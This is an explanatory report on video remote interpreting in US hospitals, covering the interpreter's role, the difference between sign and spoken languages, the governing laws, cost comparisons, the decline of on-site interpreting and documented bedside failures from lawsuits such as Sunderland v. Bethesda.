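# Video remote interpreting in US hospitals and what it shows about automating human intermediaries

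## What does a medical interpreter do, and what is video remote interpreting?

A medical interpreter relays what is said between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language. In the United States, medical interpreters serve deaf patients who use American Sign Language (ASL) and patients with limited English proficiency (LEP), the legal and medical term for people whose English is not good enough for the conversation at hand. Until the early 2000s, the interpreter was usually in the room. With video remote interpreting (VRI), the interpreter works elsewhere, often in a call centre or a home office, and appears on a screen near the patient. A large part of medical interpreting is now done remotely, by video or telephone. Some hospitals have also begun to use AI interpreters, software that turns speech in one language into speech in another during a live conversation, with no human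 interpreter.

### The interpreter's job

A medical interpreter does more than convert words from one language to another. The fullest written account of the rest of the job comes from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US body that writes a code of ethics and standards for the occupation. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) contains 32 standards. A committee drafted them after focus groups around the country, then surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people about them. NCIHC is now revising its code, partly because so much interpreting has become remote. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* divides the skills of the job into technical ones (vocabulary, grammar, memory and pronunciation) and the social ones needed to manage a tense or confusing encounter between people from different cultures.

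The accuracy rule requires interpreters to render everything, including rude remarks, pleasantries and side comments by staff who aren't involved in the patient's care. If a doctor uses a technical term, the interpreter gives the equivalent term or asks the doctor to put it more plainly, rather than simplifying it without saying so. Interpreters also say when they are speaking for themselves, so that nobody mistakes their question for the patient's.

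Often the interpreter has to ask what a speaker means. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of the draft revision, describes a family meeting about a dying patient in which the clinician says "comfort measures only" and does not explain the phrase. It could mean an end to curative treatment, a move to hospice care, or pain relief alone. The interpreter cannot interpret the phrase without knowing which the clinician means, and so asks. The family then gets a clearer explanation than the clinician first gave.

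Interpreters also watch for patients who have not understood. Some patients avoid saying "no" directly out of politeness, and a clinician may mistake this for consent. Sometimes a hospital calls a Spanish interpreter for a patient whose first language is a Mayan language, and the interpreter is best placed to notice and ask for someone else. Interpreters also manage the conversation. They ask a speaker to slow down, sort out two people talking at once, or whisper a running interpretation to an elderly patient while the patient's adult child and the doctor talk in English.

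When a cultural difference causes a problem, the interpreter points it out and leaves the patient and clinician to resolve it. The 2005 standards give the example of a clinician who prescribes an oral medicine to a patient fasting for religious reasons. The interpreter may mention the conflict but does not tell the patient what to do about it. To stay impartial, interpreters also hide their own reactions, refuse requests for advice, and avoid interpreting for relatives and close friends. In an example from NCIHC's *Supplements*, an interpreter wonders whether two blood thinners are safe together. The interpreter should ask the clinician, then interpret the question for the patient so that both know it was asked. Interpreters take a patient's side only when serious harm is imminent and nobody else is dealing with it.

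These are the profession's statements of good practice, and plenty of interpreting falls short of them. NCIHC wrote the 2005 standards because the quality of interpreting was uneven across the country. It wrote them for spoken-language interpreters, after reviewing the standards of the separate body for sign language interpreters. The core of the role is much the same for both groups, but their working conditions differ a great deal when they interpret by video.

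### Why a screen suits speech better than signing

American Sign Language (ASL) is distinct from English. NIDCD, the federal institute that funds research on deafness, describes it as a complete natural language with its own word order and rules of word formation. Signers express much of its grammar with the face and body. An English speaker can turn a statement into a question by raising the pitch of the voice, while an ASL user raises the eyebrows, widens the eyes and tilts the body forward. If the video crops or blurs the signer's face, a question may come across as a statement.

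When a Spanish-speaking patient talks to a doctor through a remote interpreter, sound carries the speech in both directions. Video lets the interpreter see a wince or a puzzled look, but the conversation can continue if the picture freezes. With a deaf patient who signs, each direction needs both sound and video. The interpreter hears the doctor and signs to the patient on screen, then watches the patient's signed reply and speaks it to the doctor. If the picture fails, the interpreting stops. Spoken-language interpreters in clinics generally wait for a pause before speaking, while sign language interpreters, as NCIHC notes in its tips for clinicians, typically work simultaneously. A two-second freeze that might fall in a silence during a spoken session would therefore probably cut out part of a sentence during a signed one.

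Hospital staff who have trouble with the screen often turn to pen and paper or assume that the patient can lip-read, but neither works for many ASL users. Signed languages have no written form, so staff write notes in English, which is a second language for many of these patients. The American Hospital Association's *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Populations* compares it to a foreign language for most deaf people who rely on ASL. The Texas Medical Association's *Communicating With Patients Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* repeats a widely quoted figure that only about 30 percent of spoken words are visible on the lips. Lip-reading is even harder in a hospital, where patients are ill or groggy from anaesthesia, staff wear masks, and the vocabulary is unfamiliar, as Mayo Clinic Health System's *Beyond words* points out.

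In *What are Deaf sign language users' experiences as patients in healthcare services?*, Rogers, Lovell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 papers, 29 of them from the United States, and found the same failures repeatedly. Patients could not see the clinician's face well enough to lip-read, or received notes in a language they read poorly. Some went home unsure how often to use an inhaler. Patients who had an interpreter reported that they could ask questions and discuss their condition. Most of the papers used interviews and focus groups, so they are better evidence of how communication fails than of how often it does.

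These points don't hold for every deaf person. Some read English easily, some lip-read well, and many people with hearing loss do not sign. The Department of Justice's *ADA Business Brief* treats notes as adequate for a question about a room number or a purchase in the gift shop. It says hospitals may need an interpreter to discuss symptoms, diagnosis, consent and discharge instructions. It also advises against using relatives, who may be unable to interpret accurately in an emergency.

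Some deaf patients need more than a skilled ASL interpreter. They may use another country's sign language or gestures developed within one family, or they may be children whose language is still developing. Hospitals can bring in a certified deaf interpreter, a deaf professional who works alongside the hearing one. The doctor speaks, the hearing interpreter signs in ASL, and the deaf interpreter puts the message into a form the patient can follow. The patient's reply goes back through both interpreters in reverse order. The National Association of the Deaf's *Video Remote Interpreting (VRI) in Healthcare Settings*, a letter to healthcare providers, also recommends deaf interpreters where abuse, trauma or mental illness is involved.

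### A video session from start to finish

About 500,000 deaf or hard-of-hearing Americans rely mainly on ASL, according to an estimate from a 2006 paper cited in *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care* (Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar, 2019). Many of them have encountered the equipment described in the 2019 paper. It is usually a tablet, sometimes on a rolling stand, which a staff member brings in after the patient arrives.

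The staff member picks a language from a list and presses a button to place the call. The list usually has separate entries for ASL and "deaf interpreter", and staff who do not know the second term can easily miss it. The call travels over the internet, generally by the hospital's wireless network, to an interpreter at a call centre or at home. The patient's wait depends on how quickly staff get the device working and whether a suitable interpreter is free.

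When an interpreter answers the call, they fill the screen and the patient's own image appears in a small box in the corner. Good practice is for the interpreter to then briefly introduce themselves and explain their role to everyone present. Ideally, the clinician also briefs the interpreter, for example by warning them that the conversation will include bad news or that the patient has just had a stroke and may be hard to understand. In an emergency, the interpreter may have to start without an introduction or briefing.

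During the conversation, the tablet's camera normally points at the deaf patient because the interpreter has to see the signing. The interpreter therefore cannot see the clinician, and misses it when the clinician points at a scan or at the patient's abdomen and says "here". An interpreter in the room could turn to look. Remote interpreters also have more trouble than on-site interpreters separating the doctor's voice from the sounds of a monitor, a corridor and a second nurse. They can ask for help, but someone else has to move the tablet or shut the door.

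The interpreting company Propio requires its interpreters to turn off their cameras whenever the clinician is out of the room and turn them back on when the clinician returns, according to *Interpreter Dos and Donts* (2026), a guide it gives its clients. The company's reasons are privacy and professionalism, which are fair, but a deaf patient who thinks of a question in the meantime has nobody to sign it to.

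A video session ends when someone disconnects. If a doctor comes back an hour later, staff place a new call, and the interpreter who answers may know nothing of the earlier conversation. By contrast, Kushalnagar and colleagues note that an on-site interpreter in an emergency department would often stay for the whole visit.

### Services that resemble it

Telephone interpreting is the older remote service and works only for spoken languages. The interpreter can hear the room but not see it. NCIHC, in advice that a Kentucky state guide reproduces, warns that clinicians are more likely to skip the opening introduction over the telephone. The clinician may not notice the omission, but a patient who has never used such a service does not know who is speaking.

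Video relay service (VRS) looks almost identical to VRI, since in both a deaf person signs to an interpreter on a screen, but VRS is for making telephone calls. A deaf patient at home signs to a relay interpreter, who telephones the clinic, speaks to the receptionist, and signs back the answer. A federal fund pays for VRS. *Video Relay Services*, a consumer guide from the Federal Communications Commission, states that people may not use the service when they are together in one place. A hospital therefore cannot use relay calls as a free substitute for VRI, which it has to pay for.

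In tactile interpreting, a patient who is both deaf and blind follows the signs by touch, with their hands on the interpreter's. Deafblind patients with a little remaining sight need an interpreter who signs close to their face. NCIHC's *Interpreting for Deafblind Patients* (2024) stresses that both methods require the interpreter to be near the patient, so video interpreting does not work for these patients, however good the connection.

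### The three statutes

Federal law makes hospitals responsible for arranging communication with patients. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires governments, businesses and nonprofits that serve the public, including hospitals, to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with everyone else. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The federal health department (HHS 2017) explains that Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 builds on older civil rights laws. Section 1557 forbids discrimination in health programmes on grounds that include disability and national origin, and the ban on national-origin discrimination protects patients with limited English.

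Disability law requires hospitals to provide "effective communication" for deaf patients and for deaf companions such as a spouse or parent. An "auxiliary aid" is any service or device that helps to meet this standard, from a notepad to an interpreter. The Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements* defines a "qualified interpreter" as one who can interpret effectively, accurately and impartially in both directions, using any specialised vocabulary the conversation needs. VRI counts as an auxiliary aid if it meets standards for picture, sound and staff training.

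### Removing the presence and removing the person

In video remote interpreting, the interpreter works by video instead of in the room. They cannot walk round the bed, draw a curtain or see a patient exchange looks with a husband standing off camera. NCIHC ranks on-site interpreters highest for what they can perceive and telephone interpreters lowest, with video in between, depending on the device. But a video interpreter is still a trained person who can ask what "comfort measures only" means, admit to choosing the wrong word, or realise that the patient does not really speak Spanish.

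An AI interpreter replaces that person with software, so the conversation no longer includes a third human who owes a duty to both sides. The software converts the words, but the interpreter's other tasks get done only if developers have built them in or the clinician or patient takes them on. A program could in principle ask a doctor to repeat the name of a drug, or warn that an answer does not fit the question. Testing is needed to establish whether the products hospitals buy do this, and do it reliably.

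Moving an interpreter onto a screen and replacing the interpreter with AI are not entirely separate changes. Much of an interpreter's judgement depends on what they can see and hear, so a bad enough video link takes away some of that judgement as well as their physical presence. The changes also don't lie on a single scale, because an AI system with a camera might have a good deal of visual information while a human interpreter on the telephone has none. The patients differ too. AI interpreters of the kind described here turn speech into speech, so they serve people with limited English, whereas much of the conflict over video has concerned deaf people who sign.

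## Why did hospitals switch to video, and what happened to on-site interpreters?

Hospitals switched mainly because video costs less for short conversations and is easier to arrange at short notice. On-site interpreters have to travel, and agencies recover that time by selling interpreters in blocks, usually of at least two hours. The *Hawaii Administrative Rules* describe the two-hour minimum as compensation for travel time. Video interpreters don't travel, so companies can charge by the minute. Kushalnagar and colleagues give the example of a 20-minute appointment with a deaf patient. The clinic pays for two hours if the interpreter comes in person, and for roughly the time it uses if the interpreter works by video. The clinic also avoids cancellation fees with on-demand video, because nobody books the interpreter in advance.

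### The price of twenty minutes and of three days

In 2020, an on-site sign language interpreter in North Carolina might charge $70 to $120 an hour or more, typically with a two-hour minimum, according to *Policies, Procedures, and System Practices to Ensure Appropriate Care* (2020), a chapter from the North Carolina Institute of Medicine. Sedgwick County, Kansas, compared nine bids from autumn 2025 in its *RFP #25-0032 Contract*. The companies asked for $47 to $180 an hour on site, all with a two-hour minimum, and $1.25 to $3.50 a minute for on-demand video. A hospital system with more business to offer may pay less than the county.

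Trusted Translations, one of the three companies the county chose, charges $95 an hour on site and $2.50 a minute for on-demand video. A 20-minute appointment costs $50 by video and $190 on site before mileage, the same on-site price as a two-hour appointment. With one interpreter on site, video becomes more expensive after 76 minutes, and two hours of video costs $300. But the company may send two interpreters to a booking of more than an hour, which would raise the on-site price for two hours to $380.

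Suppose a deaf patient spends three days in hospital. Doctors, nurses and therapists come and go, talking with the patient for perhaps 90 minutes a day in total. An on-site interpreter who stays for eight hours each day costs $2,280 over the three days and spends most of that time waiting. If staff turn the video on only for conversations, the hospital pays for 270 minutes, or $675. The on-site interpreter would be cheaper only if the conversations filled more than about five hours a day. Covering the nights as well would raise the on-site cost to $6,840, even at the daytime rate.

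Only part of that saving is worth having. An on-site interpreter who is waiting between conversations can help when a nurse or the patient has an unplanned question. With video, somebody has to fetch the tablet and place a call, and the hospital also saves money whenever they don't bother. If the hospital books an on-site interpreter for one two-hour block a day, to cover an hour of the most important conversation, and uses video for the other half hour, the three days cost $795, only $120 more than video alone. But the block is hard to schedule because ward rounds and test results rarely keep to a timetable.

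Billing increments also affect what hospitals pay. The State of Maine's ASL price list has on-site interpreting at $68 an hour and video at $2.45 a minute, but the company bills video in 15-minute steps. A 20-minute call is billed as 30 minutes and costs $73.50, compared with $136 on site if the minimum there is also two hours. A nurse's two-minute question costs $36.75. AMN Healthcare (2026), which sells video interpreting, claims that one health system overpaid by $400,000 for ASL, despite a lower price per minute, because its sessions ran longer. This is advertising, but the mechanism is plausible, since hospitals are also billed for the time people spend repeating themselves.

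With spoken languages, video is often cheaper by the hour as well. The Hawaii State Procurement Office's *On-Demand Interpretation and Translation Services* (2026) lists one company that charges $100 an hour on site for common languages and 71 cents a minute by video, or less than $43 an hour. A contract in the State of Arkansas' *Remote Interpreting and Translating Services* (2025) sets video rates at 77 cents a minute for Spanish and $1.50 for ASL.

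Many hospitals employ their own Spanish interpreters, though, which makes the comparison much closer. Median pay for interpreters and translators employed by hospitals was $63,000 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. That is about $30 an hour for full-time work, the price of 39 minutes of video at the Arkansas rate. An employee who interprets for more than about 40 minutes an hour is therefore cheaper than video, before counting benefits and the time spent walking between wards. A busy hospital might have enough Spanish interpreting to reach that level, but is unlikely to have enough in Vietnamese or Somali.

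### Emergencies, nights, distance and rare languages

Speed is the strongest argument for video. When a deaf patient arrives unannounced in an emergency department, an on-site interpreter has to stop what they are doing and travel there. In agreements with the University of Utah's hospitals and a trauma centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, HHS allowed two hours for an interpreter to appear, either in person or by video. Interpreters can be hard to find for planned appointments too. Washington State's Health Care Authority advises clinics to request a sign language interpreter at least three weeks ahead because there are too few interpreters.

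The companies on Hawaii's list must connect 95 percent of remote calls within 30 seconds of learning which language the caller needs. For eight common languages, including Spanish and Tagalog, the call is free if interpreting has not begun within a minute. These are state contract targets, and they leave out the time staff spend finding the tablet and logging in. Even so, the wait for a remote interpreter is measured in minutes, compared with hours for an on-site one. Willamette Valley Medical Center (2025), an Oregon hospital that introduced video in August 2024, also promises interpreters "within seconds".

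The price gap between on-site and video interpreting widens at night. Sorenson, a large provider of ASL interpreting, adds $35 an hour for on-site work between six in the evening and seven in the morning, and another $60 an hour for requests made within two business days of the appointment. Under the Arkansas contract, the price per minute is the same at all hours. Yale New Haven Health's *Strengthening our C.O.R.E* introduced a new video supplier to staff with the example of an emergency patient at two in the morning who speaks no English. Few hospitals could keep a range of interpreters in the building at that hour.

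Distance also makes on-site interpreters more expensive. At 70 cents a mile, the federal rate that most of the Kansas bidders use, an interpreter who lives 100 miles from a rural hospital adds $140 for the round trip. The hospital then pays $330 for a 20-minute conversation and has to wait for the interpreter to arrive. For rare languages, there may be nobody within driving distance. Hawaii's list includes well over 100 languages, among them Mam, Kosraean and Kunama, and the company that charges 71 cents a minute for Spanish charges only three cents more for the rare ones.

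How much a hospital gains from video interpreting depends on what it did before. *Enhancing patient safety* (Kletečka-Pulker, Parrag and colleagues, 2021) describes a government-backed pilot in Austria that gave 12 clinical sites access to professional interpreters by video. Before the pilot, 81 percent of the staff who answered a questionnaire had used patients' relatives to interpret, and 42 percent had used other patients. Only 12 percent were satisfied with these arrangements. Of the 58 staff who rated the video service, 88 percent called it good or very good, and they valued quick access and the absence of family influence. The published results leave out the patients' views.

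The pilot also gives reason to doubt that convenience alone changes behaviour. Over six months the sites made only 213 video calls. More than half came from a pension assessment centre, which had an explicit legal duty to provide an interpreter, while the three hospital wards together made about one percent.

### From backup to first choice

Deaf organisations, at least, first saw video as a supplement to on-site interpreters. The National Association of the Deaf's *Minimum Standards for Video Remote Interpreting Services in Medical Settings* calls it an "interim solution" for times when an on-site interpreter may not be immediately available. On this view, a hospital starts the video, requests an on-site interpreter and switches when that person arrives.

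In practice, hospitals often offered only video interpreting. The clearest evidence is from Baptist Health, a South Florida hospital group that two deaf patients sued. One of its administrators testified that, because of the technology, "we have largely moved away from using in-house interpreters", and that the hospitals used video "as our live interpreter". The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted her in *Silva v. Baptist Health South Florida, Inc.* (2017). Baptist had not given up on-site interpreters entirely. There was evidence that one of the patients had an in-person interpreter in January 2011, six times in 2014 and again in March 2015, although she later contradicted some of it. The judges treated whether Baptist had a blanket video policy as a disputed fact.

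On-site interpreting can decline without anyone deciding against it. A nurse who has a tablet on the ward and an agency's telephone number in a folder will probably try the tablet first. Once the hospital has bought the equipment, each further call costs little, and an on-site booking becomes an exception that somebody has to request and justify. The shortage of interpreters also favors video. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals lack sign language interpreters in ER* attributes hospitals' interest in video to on-site interpreters being expensive and hard to find. Connecticut legislators proposed accepting additional interpreter certifications, according to Connecticut Public's *Interpreter Shortage Challenges Appropriate Medical Care For Deaf Patients* (2022).

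Federal regulators also accepted video as part of a civil rights remedy. St. Francis Health Center in Kansas had admitted a deaf patient for surgery without providing a sign language interpreter, according to a complaint to HHS's civil rights office. In response, the hospital changed its policy to give patients written notice of their right to an interpreter, trained its staff, adopted a new waiver form, and installed a video system that included ASL. HHS lists the case among its enforcement successes, on a page it last reviewed in 2015. The decision was reasonable, since the complaint was about having no interpreter at all. But it also showed other hospitals that buying a video system could help resolve a civil rights complaint.

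*Transforming interpretation at Yale New Haven Hospital*, a Yale Daily News article, reports that the hospital revised its interpreting rules in December 2019 after legal pressure over its services for deaf patients. The change mostly affected patients with limited English. Employees told the newspaper that fewer appointments now qualified for an in-person interpreter, and that follow-up visits and the daily ward round often did not. The hospital's chief experience officer described the change as part of an effort to streamline and expand services. Demand for the video carts rose so much that they became scarce.

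Other hospitals closed their interpreter departments outright. MetroWest Medical Center in Massachusetts switched to telephone and video in April, apparently of 2022, and moved extra equipment to its emergency department, giving it three devices. In a memo published by Framingham Source, managers explained that they were "standardizing our interpreter services model across the enterprise". Hospital leaders said the change eliminated a "minimal number of positions", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *7 hospitals laying off workers*.

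In autumn 2025 South Shore University Hospital on Long Island closed a 12-person interpreting unit that had served mainly Spanish-speaking patients for 22 years. Newsday reported that managers offered the interpreters other jobs and planned to rely on digital and telephone services, with some help from bilingual staff. A local language-access advocate objected that interpreting is a skill that not every bilingual employee has. In the New York State Senate's *Care Lost in Translation* (2025), State Senator Monica Martinez urged the hospital's owner to reconsider.

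At least one hospital has not relied on outside suppliers alone and works to make in-person interpreters available, although many others have moved away from them. MAHQ, an association for healthcare quality staff, published an account from the hospital, and surveyors from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, commended the hospital's efforts.

### How many patients now get a screen?

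The best figure for deaf patients comes from the survey by Kushalnagar and colleagues. Of 968 deaf adults who answered questions about video interpreting between 2016 and 2018, 555, or 57 percent, had used it in a hospital, clinic or other healthcare setting in the previous year. The sample may not match the deaf population as a whole because the researchers recruited through deaf organisations, advertisements and participants' own contacts. The share among patients who needed an interpreter was probably higher, since the people who had not used video presumably include some who had no medical appointment that year.

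There appears to be no comparable national count since then, for deaf patients or for patients with limited English, which is surprising for a service that federal law regulates. NCIOM also found that data on hospitals' interpreting practices and on complaints were not readily available in North Carolina.

Hospitals were already moving to remote interpreting before the pandemic. The Baptist testimony dates from before 2017, the deaf survey ended in 2018, and Yale changed its rules three months before the first lockdowns. In 2020 hospitals restricted who could enter their buildings, and much in-person interpreting moved to video or telephone. The shift outlasted the emergency, as the South Shore closure shows. The pandemic probably sped up the change and made it harder to reverse, but it is hard to say how much difference it made.

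There has been some pressure to reverse the switch to video. Washington State created four contracts solely for in-person sign language interpreting, and its *New DSHS Contract for Sign Language Interpreter Services* gives the community's "renewed desire" for in-person interpreters as one reason. Under the older contract, which covers both virtual and in-person work, a request could pass through three contractors in turn before the state classed it as unfilled.

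### From the ward to the call centre

Video changed where interpreters worked and how they earned money. Kushalnagar and colleagues summarise a study of 58 interpreters, about half of whom had a positive experience of remote work. They could work from home and give callers immediate access to the conversation. The other half complained of poor video, low bandwidth and a narrow view of the room through the camera. The study appears to be Napier, Skinner and Turner's international survey, *It's good for them but not so for me*, which included interpreters for video relay telephone calls as well as video remote interpreting. Because the survey was small and covered several countries, it is a weak guide to the balance of opinion among US hospital interpreters.

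Employers and buyers decide where remote interpreters work. Under Hawaii's contract, telephone interpreters for the 14 most requested languages must work in the United States from a professional facility, while interpreters for rarer languages may work from home or abroad. The contract also forbids interpreting while driving, and lists barking dogs and crying babies among the noises that should stop a call.

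Under rates that Washington State's HCA published in 2024, an interpreter earns $47.47 an hour in person. By video, they earn $3.28 for the first ten minutes and 66 cents for each minute after that. An unbroken hour on video pays $36.28, about a quarter less, and a 20-minute call pays $9.88. At these rates, an interpreter needs back-to-back calls to make a reasonable day's income. Not all interpreters are paid this way. Median pay in the industry group that includes interpreting companies was $60,850 in May 2025, only about $2,000 below the hospital figure, but the median excludes the self-employed.

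Back-to-back calls are a concern because interpreting is tiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that simultaneous interpreters may work in pairs or small teams over long periods because of mental fatigue. A second interpreter on a video call usually costs extra. One of the Kansas bidders, for example, charges its $1.82 a minute for each ASL interpreter. An interpreter who goes straight from one hospital's discharge instructions to another's cancer diagnosis also has no time to prepare or recover. Accuracy probably suffers by the end of such a shift, but there are few direct measurements from hospital work.

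On-site work is also stressful where hospitals have let their teams get too small. Sarah Roberts, a Spanish interpreter at the University of California, San Francisco, spoke of "moral distress" at knowing that the team could not cover everywhere it was needed. The hospital has increasingly used video to fill the gaps, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Spanish Interpreters in San Francisco Juggle Heavy Work Loads*, and one colleague feared that the hospital would eventually eliminate the department.

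Nationally, the number of employed interpreters and translators more than doubled while video was taking hold, from 21,910 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* to 47,950 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. Including the self-employed, the total reached 78,300 in 2023 before falling to 73,900 in 2025. The Bureau had expected 80,300 jobs by 2026, according to a 2018 report by Slator, a news site for the language industry. It now projects 75,400 in 2035, growth of 2 percent over ten years.

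The table applies the Bureau's rounded percentages to its totals, using the 2023 breakdown that Slator reported, so the figures for each group are approximate.

| Interpreters and translators | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services (includes interpreting companies) | 20,400 | 22,200 |
| Educational services | 14,100 | 11,100 |
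| Hospitals | 4,700 | 5,200 |

Self-employed work fell by about as much as total jobs did, while companies gained jobs. This could reflect a shift from freelance interpreters who drive to appointments towards companies that run remote services. There are other possible explanations, because the Bureau also counts translators of written text in this group, and they have competed with software for years.

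The trend in hospital employment is less clear. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, general hospitals employed 4,990 interpreters and translators in May 2021, 4,680 in 2022 and 4,520 in 2023, a fall of 9 percent in two years. The apparent recovery by 2025 could be due to rounding, and the 2025 figure covers a wider range of hospitals. The figures do show that hospitals as a whole still employ interpreters, although some have closed their teams.

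Age is also a problem among sign language interpreters. In a 2025 Michigan survey cited by Maryland's office for deaf and hard-of-hearing people (ODHH), about one interpreter in three was over 51, and nearly one in four expected to leave the field within ten years. The Bureau expects demand for ASL interpreters to grow, partly because of video relay calls, which draw on the same limited supply of interpreters as hospitals do.

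## How does video interpreting fail at the bedside?

The most detailed record of video interpreting going wrong on a ward comes from Bethesda Memorial Hospital in Boynton Beach, Florida. The hospital adopted video after a 2006 settlement with the Department of Justice, according to *Sandra Sunderland v. Bethesda Hospital, Inc* (2017), a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. Nine deaf patients later sued, complaining that the picture froze or blurred and that staff would not call an on-site interpreter. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued two rulings titled *Sunderland v. Bethesda Health, Inc* (2016), one in February covering three of the patients and one in May covering three others.

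The judge was deciding whether the claims should go to trial, so he had to resolve reasonable doubts in the patients' favour. Their accounts were sworn testimony that no jury had tested. The hospital produced its charts, staff testimony and video call logs, which contradict the patients in several places.

### Before the call connects

Bethesda's policy, last updated in January 2012, describes one video computer on wheels, kept in the nursing supervisor's office. A nurse who needed it asked the supervisor, who brought it to the patient and returned it afterwards. The hospital also relied on video for foreign languages, so if there was only one machine, deaf patients had to share it with everyone else who needed an interpreter.

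Until the device arrives, the patient has no interpreter and staff improvise. Barbara Drumm, who is deaf, came to the emergency room with back pain in February 2012. The machine reached her room on the third day, after her daughter complained about poor communication. That same day, her doctor explained her situation through a visitor. Drumm later told a nurse that the visitor was also deaf and could not have interpreted reliably. When she asked the next day whether the doctor was coming back, he sent word that he had already explained everything. It was hard for him to notice the problem because it seemed to him that they had already talked.

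Bethesda's triage notes record that Drumm asked to lip-read and write, and that she refused an interpreter, which she denies. Staff did use video to explain her discharge instructions, and to take her history when she came back in April 2013.

Video interpreting can fail because staff don't know how to operate the machine. Sandra Sunderland, a deaf patient, had a heart attack in October 2012 and spent several days sedated on a ventilator. When she and her son asked for an on-site interpreter on 3 November, the nurse brought the video machine instead. By Sunderland's account, the nurse seemed unsure how to use it and called in five others to help. Staff at Baptist Health could not work out how to plug theirs in, according to testimony recounted by the Eleventh Circuit in the Silva case. The same problem occurs with spoken languages. *Factors influencing the use of video interpretation compared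 to in-person interpretation*, a qualitative study of two hospitals, found that staff's lack of technical skill was a barrier to using video. The problem is probably worse with deaf patients, since a nurse may meet only a few signers a year and forget the training in between.

A machine that will not start is the easiest failure to notice, because everyone in the room can see it, but hospital managers may still not hear about it. Gary Ritson, then Bethesda's vice-president for risk management, testified that he knew of no complaint about staff being unable to operate the machine, though if Sunderland is right, six nurses knew of the problem.

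Sometimes the video equipment is there but a clinician won't wait for it. Four days later, according to Sunderland, one of her doctors said he "didn't have time" for the video while a nurse was setting it up. He pressed his hands to the side of his face as if asleep, which she took to mean that she was going home and all would be well. The next day a case manager told her, through an online interpreter, that her doctor had ordered her discharge to a skilled nursing facility. She answered that the other doctor had already approved her going straight home. The two doctors may have disagreed, but a gesture for sleep can't show where the patient will sleep or who decided it, and the mismatch came out only once there was an interpreter. According to her chart, the doctor who made the gesture also wrote notes to her during her stay.

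### When the picture fails

Sunderland said that the video "was going off and on" and freezing, but she also recalled that it ran without interruption for about six minutes while a nurse explained her medicines. The hospital's log for 6 November lists three calls, one of which lasted about four seconds. On the two days before that, staff did not use video and relied on notes, lip-reading and her son.

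Call logs are good evidence that a call took place but weak evidence of what the patient saw. John Donofrio came to Bethesda in May 2013 with food poisoning, and the log shows five video calls that day. His lawyer said they lasted between one and six minutes and argued that such short calls must reflect connection problems, though a nurse may need only three minutes to ask about vomiting. The nurse wrote in her notes that she discussed the plan of care with Donofrio and his wife through the computer interpreter and answered all their questions. Donofrio testified that there was no video, but also that he was so dizzy he kept his eyes closed most of the time and that his wife, who is also deaf, handled the communication.

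When the picture freezes, the patient often cannot tell what has been lost, and so cannot list it afterwards. The Eleventh Circuit made this point in the Silva case when it refused to require such a list. The video may also fail in only one direction. If the hospital's incoming signal is poor but its outgoing signal is fine, the interpreter sees the patient clearly and keeps signing, and the clinician hears the interpreter's voice and assumes that all is well. The patient may be the only one who knows about the problem, and has to interrupt the doctor over the failing link to report it.

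Kushalnagar and colleagues trace many of these faults to slow connections, limited bandwidth and interference on hospitals' wireless networks. Ten years after the Bethesda visits, patients were still describing such faults. Disability Rights Advocates' *Providence Sued for Discrimination against Deaf Patients at Seattle-Area Healthcare Facilities* (2022) announced a class action that alleged blurry and frozen screens and repeated disconnections. The organisation represents the patients, so its announcement gives only their side.

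Video interpreting can fail even when the picture is steady, if the camera is framed badly. Bodil Tvede, who was 81, arrived at Bethesda by ambulance in March 2011 after a stroke, unable to move an arm or leg. During her four-day stay, staff used video interpreting with her once, for eleven minutes on the first day. She testified that the picture was zoomed in so close that she could not see the interpreter's hands. She would have seen the grammar shown on the interpreter's face but missed most of the words.

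This should be the simplest failure to fix, since the interpreter only has to move back from the camera or adjust it. But the interpreter may not know how the picture looks at the other end, so someone has to tell them. A nurse who does not sign sees a clear, friendly face on the screen and has no particular reason to worry. Tvede could see the problem, but she was trying to sign after a stroke that had affected one of her arms.

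The hospital had a reasonable answer. According to its records, the machine was in her room and staff had shown her how to use it. Tvede was a retired teacher who could read, write and lip-read, and staff recorded that she communicated by notes, lip-reading and speech. Her doctor remembered no particular difficulty, and the discharge notes describe the stay as uneventful. She may well have managed better on paper than many ASL users could. Still, the chart reflects how well staff thought she understood them, and it is hard to tell a deaf patient who has followed a sentence from one who nods after lip-reading only half of it.

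### When the patient cannot use a screen

Video interpreting requires the patient to keep looking at a screen and to sign where the camera can see, which many hospital patients can't do. Rivas Velarde, Jagoe and Cuculick (2022), in *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users*, reviewed 15 papers, 12 of them from the United States, and noted that video does not work for patients who have to lie face down for an examination or who have low vision. They also found complaints about where staff could place the device. A woman in labour loses sight of the interpreter when she shuts her eyes through a contraction, or when she turns on her side and nobody moves the screen. An on-site interpreter can crouch by the pillow or wait for her to open her eyes.

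Sedation is harder, because no interpreter can communicate with a patient who is barely conscious. An interpreter can make a difference as the patient wakes. When Sunderland first woke with a breathing tube, a staff member handed her a note saying that she had had surgery and must relax. The note was a sensible start, but a signing patient with a breathing tube and only a few lines of written English has little chance to ask anything.

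Video interpreting is clearly unsuited to patients who need tactile interpreters. Staff at Swedish Medical Center First Hill in Seattle offered it to two such patients, both deaf-blind, according to *Swedish Medical Center First Hill settles allegations*, a press release from around 2020 by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington. The hospital failed to provide the first patient with a tactile interpreter several times in 2018, including for the consultation before his surgery, the surgery and the care afterwards. His brother, who was there to support him, had to interpret. The second patient went without a tactile interpreter in the emergency room and at discharge in March 2019. A third patient, who was deaf and sighted, had no qualified ASL interpreter for a meeting about her discharge after surgery.

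Swedish settled the allegations by paying $50,000 to the government and $90,000 to the people affected, including $50,000 to the first patient and $10,000 to his brother. It also agreed to train staff, log its use of interpreters and report to prosecutors every six months.

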